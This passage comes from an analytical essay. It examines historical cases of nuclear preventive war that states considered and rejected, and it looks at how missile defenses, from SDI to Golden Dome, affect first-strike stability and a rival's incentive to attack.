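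The government had already considered the idea in secret. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze considered war a "considerably greater" prospect than he had the previous fall. NSC-68 nevertheless rejected a surprise attack. It said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. It also said that an atomic blow would probably not make Moscow surrender and would leave Soviet forces able to take most of Eurasia. Since the same officials raised both moral and practical objections, it's hard to tell whether the moral one would have been enough by itself.

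The United States may have had its best opportunity to strike the Soviet Union a few years after its nuclear monopoly ended. In *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that worry about the shifting balance extended well beyond a few generals and affected policy. In the winter of 1950–51, officials thought the United States was too weak for a general war and tried to keep the fighting inside Korea. By 1953, rearmament had made them more willing to risk a wider war. In 1954, the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 150.

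In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. Army Chief of Staff Matthew Ridgway objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. President Eisenhower, who had raised the question himself in his 1953 letter to Dulles, asked a group of officers in June what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok "an area of starvation and disaster." The basic policy paper he approved that winter rejected preventive war for the United States and its allies. His refusal is better evidence of restraint than Truman's because an attack had a much greater chance of success by 1954, although Western Europe was still exposed and a few Soviet bombers might have reached the United States.

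### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell later led protests against nuclear weapons, but in the 1940s he wanted the West to use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union. According to Perkins, a philosopher who has defended him, Russell held that the West should threaten the Soviets with war, and go to war if they still refused to accept international control of atomic weapons. Perkins argues that Russell expected them to agree. That expectation wasn't absurd, since the Second World War had devastated the Soviet Union and it had no bomb. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell was still calling for preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, describes the proposal as a conditional threat meant to prevent a war.

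Russell's own statements made the dispute over whether he had advocated preventive war harder to settle. According to Time, he said in November 1948 that the West must either fight Russia "before she has the atom" or submit to its rule. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* reports that two years later the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war. The Spectator (1996) quotes a 1959 BBC interview in which Russell said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated such a war and that he didn't repent of it. Blitz thinks Russell's later descriptions of his own position were wrong.

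If Russell's ultimatum had worked, it would have dealt with the shift in power directly, as Chadefaux's bargains over future strength do. But a state that issues an ultimatum has to fight or back down if the rival refuses. If there was a one-in-five chance that Moscow would refuse, Russell was recommending a one-in-five chance of war, even if he hoped Moscow would agree. He seems to have lost confidence that it would during the crises of 1948.

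### A limited first strike during the Berlin crisis

In June 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the West until December to negotiate a German peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin. If a fight over the city became nuclear, the American war plan, SIOP-62, called for an attack with thousands of weapons, including strikes on China even if it was not in the war. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the full plan would also have killed 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

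Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, wanted the president to have an alternative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary of his memorandum for General Maxwell Taylor, describes a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. The plan had 88 aiming points at bomber bases and missile sites, including 26 staging bases that could be struck after the first wave (Burr, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, 2001). Kaysen thought the attack might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens. He hoped Moscow would spare American cities, because a limited attack would reduce "the irrational urge for revenge."

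The plan was for use if fighting broke out over Berlin, so it wasn't purely preventive. But it was attractive only because the Soviet missile force was so small. American intelligence had recently concluded that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, who interviewed several of the officials, reported in *The Wizards of Armageddon* that estimates of American deaths from retaliation ranged from two or three million to ten or fifteen million. Shorter-range Soviet weapons could have killed tens of millions in Western Europe. Some of Kennedy's aides were appalled that anyone had done the study. By Kaplan's account, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, shouted that it was crazy, and another aide compared such work to building the tracks for Nazi death trains.

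General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile forces, was more willing to strike. He told Kennedy on September 20 that if general nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should attack first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. He also doubted the estimate of only 20 pads, which made a small, clean strike look possible, and wanted to resume spy flights over the Soviet Union to look for more.

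Kennedy didn't comment on Power's advice, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. The answer, a week later, was 5 to 10 minutes if the missiles were fueled and the crews on alert, and up to three hours on routine standby. An attack would thus have had to catch the crews unprepared, which would be hardest during a crisis. Burr takes the Joint Chiefs' reply in October as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's plan. Their chairman, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 and argued that the United States had too few survivable forces to fight in the flexible way the White House wanted.

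Kennedy never had to choose, because Khrushchev dropped his deadline on October 17. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, hinted in a speech that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviets had. He used the American advantage to discourage a Soviet attack and said nothing about exploiting it.

This opportunity ended soon afterwards. By September 1963, the Soviet Union had roughly a hundred intercontinental missiles. On September 12, General Leon Johnson briefed the National Security Council on a study of nuclear war from 1964 to 1968. According to the minutes, Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States attacked first. Johnson said they would be, and agreed when Kennedy asked if this meant a nuclear stalemate. The calculations put American deaths at 30 million or more even if the United States attacked without warning.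 Kennedy concluded that preemption was not possible.

### American planning against China's bomb

Kennedy worried more about a nuclear China. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and that the United States should be ready to act unless China gave up the effort. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified files to show that officials did much more than talk about acting. The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that Kennedy himself was pressing for a military strike. Because the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, American officials worried mostly about conventional retaliation against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and about what Moscow would do.

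The U.S. military offered options for stopping China's nuclear program, but without much enthusiasm. An April 1963 report by the Joint Chiefs listed sabotage, blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, often remembered as the most aggressive of the chiefs, called overt force "unrealistic" in his covering note. He thought China might break any promise it made under pressure, and that an attack without Soviet approval could escalate. A later plan for conventional bombing required so many flights that the chiefs suggested considering a nuclear attack on the same sites.

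Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed commando raids during a visit to Washington that September. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down. He said he didn't want another operation like the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals."

Baotou would have been a poor target. It made nuclear fuel components, but American analysts believed it had a reactor making plutonium for China's first bomb. The bomb would instead use highly enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which produced its first satisfactory batch in January 1964. Analysts had thought that plant was far too small and perhaps impossible to complete. Even a raid that destroyed Baotou might have left China's first bomb almost on schedule, while Washington believed it had gained years.

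Kennedy's officials hoped mainly for help from Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. Khrushchev showed no interest at the Vienna summit in 1961. The Soviet ambassador refused to discuss China with Bundy in May 1963, and that July Khrushchev told the American envoy W. Averell Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained." The ambassador turned Bundy down again in September 1964. Kennedy had been willing to consider dropping a planned NATO nuclear force to win Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

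Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what difference a Chinese bomb would make and concluded in 1963 that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. He thought Beijing would want its weapons mainly to deter an attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study as saying that a Chinese nuclear capability "need impose no new military restrictions" on American responses to aggression in Asia. Rusk was impressed, and a White House staff member told Bundy that the study reduced the incentive to attack.

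Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself. He saw benefits, including less pressure on India and Japan to build their own bombs. But Washington might not have found all the targets, and a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild underground with better air defenses. An unprovoked attack would also anger much of the world. Bundy had written that he was "for it" when a colleague raised the subject, though the note is ambiguous and "it" could mean either preventive action or further study of it. He complained that the State Department was making too little of the problem. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three major cities.

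President Lyndon Johnson's advisers met on September 15, 1964, and decided it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." They kept open the possibility of attacking if a war with China started for other reasons, or if Moscow would join in. The president approved the same day. He was running for election as the candidate of peace and badly wanted to avoid fighting China over Vietnam, so Burr and Richelson don't credit the decision to any one reason. China tested its bomb on October 16, a day after CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

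China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power, and Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. The decision of September 1964 not to attack rested on an accurate forecast of how China would behave once it had nuclear weapons, though Kennedy and Bundy had earlier expected much worse.

### Soviet threats against China, 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union asked the United States the question that the United States had once asked it. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island on March 2, 1969, and a larger battle followed on March 15. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) describes a Soviet force of 27 to 34 divisions near the border, with plentiful armor, aircraft and nuclear-armed missiles. China had about 59 lightly armed divisions and, by the CIA's estimate, fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers that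 could carry nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union used broadcasts to remind Chinese listeners of its nuclear rockets, and its bombers practiced attacks on Chinese nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The State Department put the chance of an attack at "substantially less than fifty-fifty." National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger took the possibility more seriously.

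Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that Defense Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat." Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, while a few weapons would hardly destroy a country of China's size and would leave the Soviet Union in an endless fight. Most Soviet military specialists didn't expect Chinese nuclear weapons to survive a first strike. They feared millions of Chinese soldiers crossing the border and cutting the Trans-Siberian Railroad.

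It is unclear whether Moscow came close to attacking. The Hoover Institution describes Moscow as "seriously considering a nuclear strike." Gerson finds no evidence of this in the records now available, though he thinks Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional attack on the nuclear sites. In his account, Moscow made the threats to force China to negotiate, and they succeeded. This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence about motives, because Soviet archives are much less open than American ones and the report of Grechko's advice comes from one defector's memoir. If the threats were mostly a bluff, the case is also weak evidence of restraint, since Moscow would have had little desire to attack.

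### Sorting the reasons

| Reason for holding back | Clearest evidence | Would it restrain a state that fears for its survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of damage | The 1963 estimate of at least 30 million American deaths; Soviet fear of an endless war in 1969 | Less, because it also expects terrible losses from waiting |
| Doubt about the intelligence | Robert Johnson's warning that Washington might not know all the Chinese targets | Perhaps, but uncertainty could also make it fear that time was running out |
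| Moral objection | Truman's and Ridgway's statements; the reactions of Kennedy's aides in 1961 | Probably less, because its leaders could regard the attack as self-defense |
| Alliance politics | The exposure of Western Europe; Moscow's refusals to act against China | Only if it needed allies that didn't share its fear |
| Belief that it could live with the rival | Robert Johnson's studies of a nuclear China | No, because it wouldn't hold this belief |

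None of these governments rejected, on moral grounds alone, a plan that it expected to be decisive with few losses of its own. The records therefore can't show whether moral objections would stop a state capable of a splendid first strike. Such objections may still have had an effect earlier in the process. If Gentile is right that officers avoided speaking plainly about preventive war, some proposals probably never reached a president.

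The stronger side had reasons to fear damage even without nuclear retaliation. In 1949 and 1969 it worried about a huge army, and in 1964 about a wider war in Asia. This is somewhat reassuring about A's window, because even with a system that stopped every missile, A would still have to worry about enemy ground forces and its own exposed allies. But an army protects a country only if it can reach something the opponent cares about. The United States, for example, could not have threatened to invade the Soviet Union as China did.

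The belief that a rival was tolerable seems to have mattered most in 1964, when the target, China, could do the least damage. This belief also depended on American superiority. Robert Johnson expected China to be cautious because the United States could still destroy it. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage could not reason this way.

### Four cases and a small group of people

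Four windows without an attack are weak statistical evidence of a low risk. If the windows were independent and equally dangerous, a 53 percent chance of attack in each would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no attacks. If they amount to only two independent cases, the chance of attack in each could be as high as 78 percent with the same one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. These calculations don't estimate the most likely rate, which could be far lower.

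The cases are not independent. Nitze led the drafting of NSC-68, asked for the Joint Chiefs' 1963 study of how to coerce China, and in 1965, as navy secretary, joined in proposing that the United States sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. Bundy was national security assistant in 1961 and throughout the debate over China. The United States made three of the decisions, and it had elected presidents, a free press and allies it wanted to keep. A different kind of government with the same forces might have decided differently.

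Chance also played a part. Khrushchev could have said yes to Harriman. Kennedy died before Robert Johnson finished his study of an attack, and Burr and Richelson think nobody will ever know what he would have done. In 1969, Ho Chi Minh's funeral gave Moscow an opportunity to propose talks with Beijing when tension was near its height. The record is also biased, because a case that ended in a large nuclear war might have left few archives and few historians.

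Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, while policymakers want lessons they can apply to new situations. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theories nor histories have fully explained American leaders' important choices about nuclear weapons. The records are still better evidence than a count of the rivals that did not strike. They show that officials repeatedly noticed the opportunity to attack, worked out what an attack would involve and found it less attractive than it had first seemed. Closer study weakened the argument for attacking China, but it did not always have that effect. Kaysen's 1961 study made a first strike look more feasible than the existing war plan did.

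### The side that was behind

In each of these episodes, the trailing state also refrained from attacking the stronger side's nuclear forces. The Soviet Union worked on its own bomb during the American monopoly, and China worked on one in the early 1960s. But neither had much hope of successfully attacking American laboratories or bomber bases. Their restraint is weak evidence of what B would do, because B can raid A's project and has a nuclear arsenal to discourage full-scale retaliation.

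China in 1969 is the closest case to a nuclear state believing that a disarming strike was near. After its leaders learned in August that Moscow had been sounding out foreign governments about a strike, they ordered civilians to dig shelters and agreed to talks they had been avoiding. They then decided that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. When the dates they expected it on passed quietly, they took this as a sign that it was still coming. Mao and most of the leadership left Beijing in October, and on October 18 Defense Minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert without Mao's prior approval. His order included a type of missile that was not yet operational.

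China hid, dispersed and negotiated, and threatened a long conventional war if the Soviets attacked. It did not strike first, but it had few nuclear weapons, and its leaders thought the country's size and manpower could save it even after a nuclear strike. A smaller state, or one that expected its rival's new weapons to make size and manpower irrelevant, would have less reason to wait. The same Chinese leaders had ordered the March ambush against a far stronger nuclear power as a deterrent, and Gerson finds that the nuclear balance had little apparent influence on their decision. Moscow saw the ambush as aggression and responded with the threats that so frightened Beijing.

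## Missile defenses under construction

Missile defense programs come closer to B's position than those four episodes do, because in those episodes the stronger side wasn't building anything that would cancel the other's retaliation.

### Why a partial shield favors the first strike

A missile defense that does little against a full attack can still remove the danger of retaliation after a first strike. Suppose state A has a shield that can stop 100 warheads and state B has 1,000 warheads. If B launches all of them, 900 get through. If A strikes first and destroys 900 of them, the shield can stop the remaining 100, which would otherwise be enough to destroy A's main cities.

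In a crisis, both governments then have a reason to strike first. None of B's warheads land on A if A strikes first, but 900 do if B strikes first.

Retaliation might do even worse than this against a real shield. In *Strategic Defenses*, the physicist Steve Fetter (1994) examined a proposed American system of about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground, sized to stop the 100 warheads on one Russian submarine. Orbiting interceptors are spread around the globe, so only a few are close enough to hit missiles launched from one place at one time. Missiles that survive a first strike would leave from many places at different times, which brings more interceptors within reach. Fetter estimated that the system could attack about six times as many land-based missiles if they came from bases across Russia instead of a single point. For submarine missiles fired at irregular intervals from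 two or three patrol areas, the multiple could be eight to sixteen.

Fetter calculated that if the United States attacked on an ordinary day, Russia could retaliate with about 830 warheads, and fewer than 30 would get past the shield. Those could still kill 5 to 10 million people. In a crisis, with more submarines at sea and bombers ready to take off, Russia could kill at least 50 million. Fetter assumed that each of the shield's two layers would stop 90 percent of what it engaged, which he called highly ambitious. A real shield would probably stop less, but Russian planners who had to assume the worst could not rely on that.

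### Measuring first-strike stability

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, spent much of the 1980s trying to quantify this problem, and he describes the work in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. He used "first-strike stability" for the part of crisis stability that depends only on the two sides' weapons and how they deploy them. Stress, bad information and misread intentions also matter in a crisis, but he didn't think anyone could quantify them.

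Kent defined the cost of a nuclear war to each side as

damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

Damage is a fraction of everything the victim values. The 0.3 reflects his assumption that governments care more about protecting themselves than about hurting the enemy. His stability index divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means neither side gains by going first, and an index near 0 means at least one side gains a lot.

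For example, suppose whoever strikes first suffers damage of 0.7 and inflicts 0.8. Going first costs 0.76 and going second costs 0.89, so the index is about 0.73. If shields reduce the damage to the first striker to 0.2, the two costs become 0.26 and 1.04, and the index falls to about 0.06.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability in the superpowers' forces when neither side had missile defenses. It also found that simply cutting the number of weapons did little to improve stability and could reduce it, because the type of weapons and how they were based mattered more.

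Missile defenses changed the result. In one of Kent's illustrations, each side can stop 3,800 warheads. The Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads, including 5,000 that can destroy missile silos. The United States has 5,000, including 3,000 that are safe on submarines. If the Soviets strike first, 1,200 of their silo-destroying warheads get through and leave about 800 American land-based warheads. The United States retaliates with those and the 3,000 on submarines, but Soviet defenses stop all 3,800. If the Soviets wait, the United States could fire all 5,000, and 1,200 would get through. Kent called this "conditional survival" because the Soviet Union is safe from missiles only if it attacks first.

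Kent's team tried many combinations of American and Soviet shields and found a "sinkhole" of instability in the middle of the range, where the American shield could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet shield 2,000 to 5,000. Kent recalled that a senior official of the missile defense program said, "This is where we want to be," while pointing near the lowest point on the chart.

Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, concluded that the United States could reach a strong defense without a dangerous middle period if the defenses could survive attack. They considered this less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding silo-killing weapons without better protecting their own forces. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, were less hopeful about nationwide shields. They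 thought a small one might stop accidental launches and attacks by third countries without doing harm, but Washington's planned first phase seemed too big.

Kent's index could stay high for years while B had a strong preventive motive, because it compares nuclear attacks using the forces that exist on a given day and leaves out a raid on an unfinished shield. The index rates a world in which only one side has a strong shield as fairly stable, since the undefended side suffers terribly whether it strikes first or second and so gains little by going first. The running example reaches that point in year 8.

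### What Moscow feared in the 1980s

President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on March 23, 1983. The program was to develop weapons, many of them in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Within days, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking a first-strike capability that would leave Soviet forces unable to strike back, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

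Soviet officials saw the shield as one part of a larger American effort. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs their reaction from the papers of a senior Soviet defense adviser. The United States was also fielding more accurate long-range missiles, and in late 1983 it began deploying Pershing II missiles, which could hit Soviet targets from West Germany within about ten minutes. Washington said that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners doubted it. Accurate missiles, short warning and a shield to intercept any surviving Soviet missiles would together amount to the combination that B fears. American analysts applied the same logic to Moscow. In a 1983 intelligence estimate that Podvig quotes, they judged that the Soviets probably valued their own missile defenses mainly against a weakened American retaliation.

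Soviet fear of a Western nuclear attack predated SDI. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide alert, known as RYaN, and told officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing one. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified records, has released Soviet documents from the period. They include KGB reports from Ukraine on the public's fear of war, and a November 1983 article in which Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov acknowledged that the Soviets could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack.

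Other documents from the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger, partly to stop the Pershing II deployment. John McMahon, then acting director of the CIA, wrote in early 1984 that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilize their people. The alarm could also have been both real and used as propaganda. In either case, the alert of the early 1980s is evidence about fear of an imminent attack, which might have led Moscow to preempt. It is much weaker evidence about whether Moscow would have attacked an unfinished missile defense.

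### The half-built shield as a target

Americans discussed the possibility that the Soviet Union would attack a space-based missile defense before it was finished. Its interceptors and sensors would have passed over Soviet territory several times a day, and the Soviets could have destroyed them without killing anyone. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that ground-launched nuclear weapons could threaten every version of the system then planned. An attack in orbit might therefore have looked less reckless to Moscow than a raid on radar sites in Alaska. But the United States also relied on satellites to detect missile launches, so it might have interpreted an attack on satellites as the start of a nuclear war. The United States might also have used a partly finished shield to attack Soviet satellites first, since interceptors that can hit missiles can usually hit satellites.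 Fetter pointed out that Russia might fear losing contact with its nuclear forces this way.

In February 1985, Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, set out two tests for any missile defense. It had to be able to survive an attack, because a vulnerable defense would be a tempting target for a first strike. It also had to be cheaper to expand than the weapons needed to overcome it. If stopping one more warhead costs $20 million and adding one costs $10 million, the attacker can restore its old position for half what the defender spends. Congress wrote similar tests into law that year.

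A missile defense that passed both tests, being hard to attack and too expensive to overwhelm, would have been worse for the Soviet Union than one that failed them. It would have left Moscow with little option except to attack early, while the first parts were being installed. Nitze proposed that the two countries manage the change together, cutting offensive weapons as both built defenses.

Reagan responded by offering to share the technology, and he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. The offer was a simple case of the commitment problem because the Soviet Union would have had to cut its missiles while trusting a later American president to hand over the most valuable military technology in the world.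 Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI testing to laboratories and withdrew large concessions on offensive weapons when Reagan refused. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, looks back on the summit in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* and describes a history of missed opportunities and misunderstandings.

### What the Soviet Union did instead of striking

The Soviet Union first tried to match the American program. In July 1985 its leaders approved a large set of research projects on missile defense and space weapons, meant to make a Soviet shield possible by 1995 if they decided they needed one. According to Podvig, many of these projects were older, and the defense industry used SDI to get money for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Forces Chief Warns on 'Star Wars'* reports on an article in which Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, threatened to put nuclear weapons in space if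 the American program continued.

The most dramatic project was Skif, a laser intended to destroy satellites. The Soviets launched a mock-up on a giant new rocket in May 1987, after canceling most of the mock-up's experiments to avoid damaging arms control talks. A software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on Skif stopped within months.

By then Moscow had found cheaper ways to counter the shield. A government commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1987 the military presented two programs of countermeasures. One was meant to get missiles through the shield, using engines that burn out sooner, spinning missile bodies that spread a laser's heat, decoys, and warheads that glide or maneuver. Designers also studied splitting a heavy missile into eight second stages,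 which would have given the shield eight targets early in flight instead of one. The other program was meant to attack the shield's satellites, mostly by improving interceptors that the Soviets already had or were developing.

Most of these ideas used proven technology, and Podvig found that having the plans gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to proceed with arms reductions. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II. They never had to deploy the first program's countermeasures, because the United States never deployed SDI. According to Physics Today, Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Soviet space research institute, later joked that the Americans had oversold SDI and the Soviets had overbought it.

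The case is reassuring only about worried governments that have time, and it is a weak test of what they do when time is short. Moscow's experts expected the exotic weapons to be at least 15 years away, which corresponds to a point barely past year 0 in the running example. Podvig finds no sign that limiting SDI was even the Soviet Union's main goal in the arms talks.

### After the ABM Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each superpower to a small defense at fixed sites. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, citing the danger from countries such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He was right about the system that followed. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If it fired four at each incoming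 warhead, as analysts usually assume, it could engage 11 of the roughly 1,500 warheads Russia had deployed.

Russia prepared for a larger American missile defense anyway. In March 2018 Putin presented several new delivery systems and said they were a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Russell, in *Diverging Objectives*, treats them as asymmetric responses to missile defense. One is Avangard, a glider that flies lower than an ordinary warhead and can change course. It entered service in 2019 and descends from Albatros, a project Soviet designers proposed in 1987 to defeat SDI. Another is Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

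The strangest of Russia's weapons for getting past missile defenses is Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal city or port. Interceptors in space or on land cannot hit it. At the speeds usually reported, it would need two days or more to cross the Atlantic, which makes it nearly useless for a surprise attack but acceptable for retaliation. In October 2025, Putin announced that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. Because Poseidon depends on a few special submarines, it is much better at getting past missile defenses than at surviving a first strike that finds those submarines.

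China has also responded to missile defenses by building up its offensive forces. In the mid-1960s, when both superpowers were developing missile defenses, China began work on multiple warheads, decoys and a weapon that would travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit, according to Fetter. More recently it has built over 300 new missile silos, tested a glider launched from a partial orbit and expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads. American missile defense is probably one of several reasons for this buildup. China also worries about accurate conventional weapons and a war over Taiwan.

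### Golden Dome in December 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. The program, Golden Dome, is now expected to take longer than the three years first estimated, and its first stage is much more modest than the original order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that this stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would use technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

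Rivals have less to fear from the first stage. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack helps the United States retaliate, but does little to save its cities from a full-scale counterattack. Still, Moscow and Beijing can't be sure that the United States won't expand the system beyond that stage.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does everything Trump's order calls for. The two figures are for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design. The most expensive part would be interceptors in orbit, which the CBO thinks could cost over $700 billion. Guetlein has said he would drop them if they proved too expensive, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the Russian news site The Insider.

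No country has yet deployed interceptors in orbit. Guetlein said in August that 12 companies had passed ground tests, some by sending data from sensors to interceptors and others by running spacecraft engines. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition because of weak results in that first phase. Flight tests are to begin in 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a successful Golden Dome test in June 2026, according to the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty.

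Money may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Trump asked for another $18 billion through a party-line bill, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to pass. In Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, the program's head warns that the effort would probably end without additional funding. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have questioned the cost and the need. Deputy director Marcia Holmes said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that work is continuing for now on money from 2026.

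Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called it extremely provocative. Neither government has publicly threatened to attack it.

### Building time and response time

| Program | Started | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI | 1983 | Never; ended in 1993 | – |
| 44 American interceptors after the ABM Treaty | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
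| Golden Dome, second stage | 2025 | 2035 (planned) | 10 |
| Soviet missiles with countermeasures to SDI | 1987 | Mid-1990s (planned) | About 8 |
| China's new silo fields | About 2020 | 2022 | About 2 |
| Avangard, from the first Albatros proposal | 1987 | 2019 | 32, with long interruptions |

New kinds of weapon can take as long to build as a missile defense, or longer, but rivals can respond faster with the weapons they already have. Russia can put more warheads on its existing missiles within months to a few years, and the last treaty limiting such warheads expired in February 2026. Rivals can also send more submarines to sea almost at once. Fetter warned that such quick measures are dangerous because accidents and misunderstandings are more likely when forces are on higher alert.

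Rivals can also respond more cheaply. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because most of them would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. Ten missiles launched together from one area might require ten times as many. By those figures, Golden Dome would badly fail Nitze's second test. But the original 1,600 might stop ten missiles fired one at a time from ten distant places, and retaliation after a first strike would look more like that.

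In each of these cases the rival expanded or diversified its forces rather than attacking the missile defenses. The Western powers responded to Soviet defenses in the same way. The United States put multiple warheads on its missiles in the 1960s and 1970s partly because it feared a nationwide Soviet defense, and Britain spent heavily on decoys to get past the defenses around Moscow.

Missile defenses may not have caused all of this buildup. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes that American programs drive the other side's. The Soviet Union kept adding warheads long after the United States had given up most of its defenses in 1972. This is an objection to the claim that missile defenses start arms races, and it doesn't suggest that rivals would have attacked.

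The historical record is limited because no country facing a rival's missile defenses has had to choose between attacking and being disarmed. Each had a less drastic option and took it.

### A shield that outpaced its rivals

A calculation with invented numbers shows how speed could remove that option. Suppose 100 of B's warheads would survive a first strike. B needs two years to start producing more and then adds 50 survivable ones a year. If A's shield can stop 40 more warheads each year, B's retaliation shrinks to 20 warheads after two years and then slowly recovers. If the shield can stop 60 more each year, B's retaliation falls to zero after 20 months, before new production begins, and never recovers. B would have to attack or give in during those 20 months. If B could start producing after one year instead of two, it would have five years to decide against the same shield.

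A modest increase in A's speed or a modest delay in B's response can therefore change B's choices completely. Faster research could help both sides, since it might also produce better decoys and quieter submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China, with its own AI industry, will keep up with the United States and that Russia will eventually fall behind.

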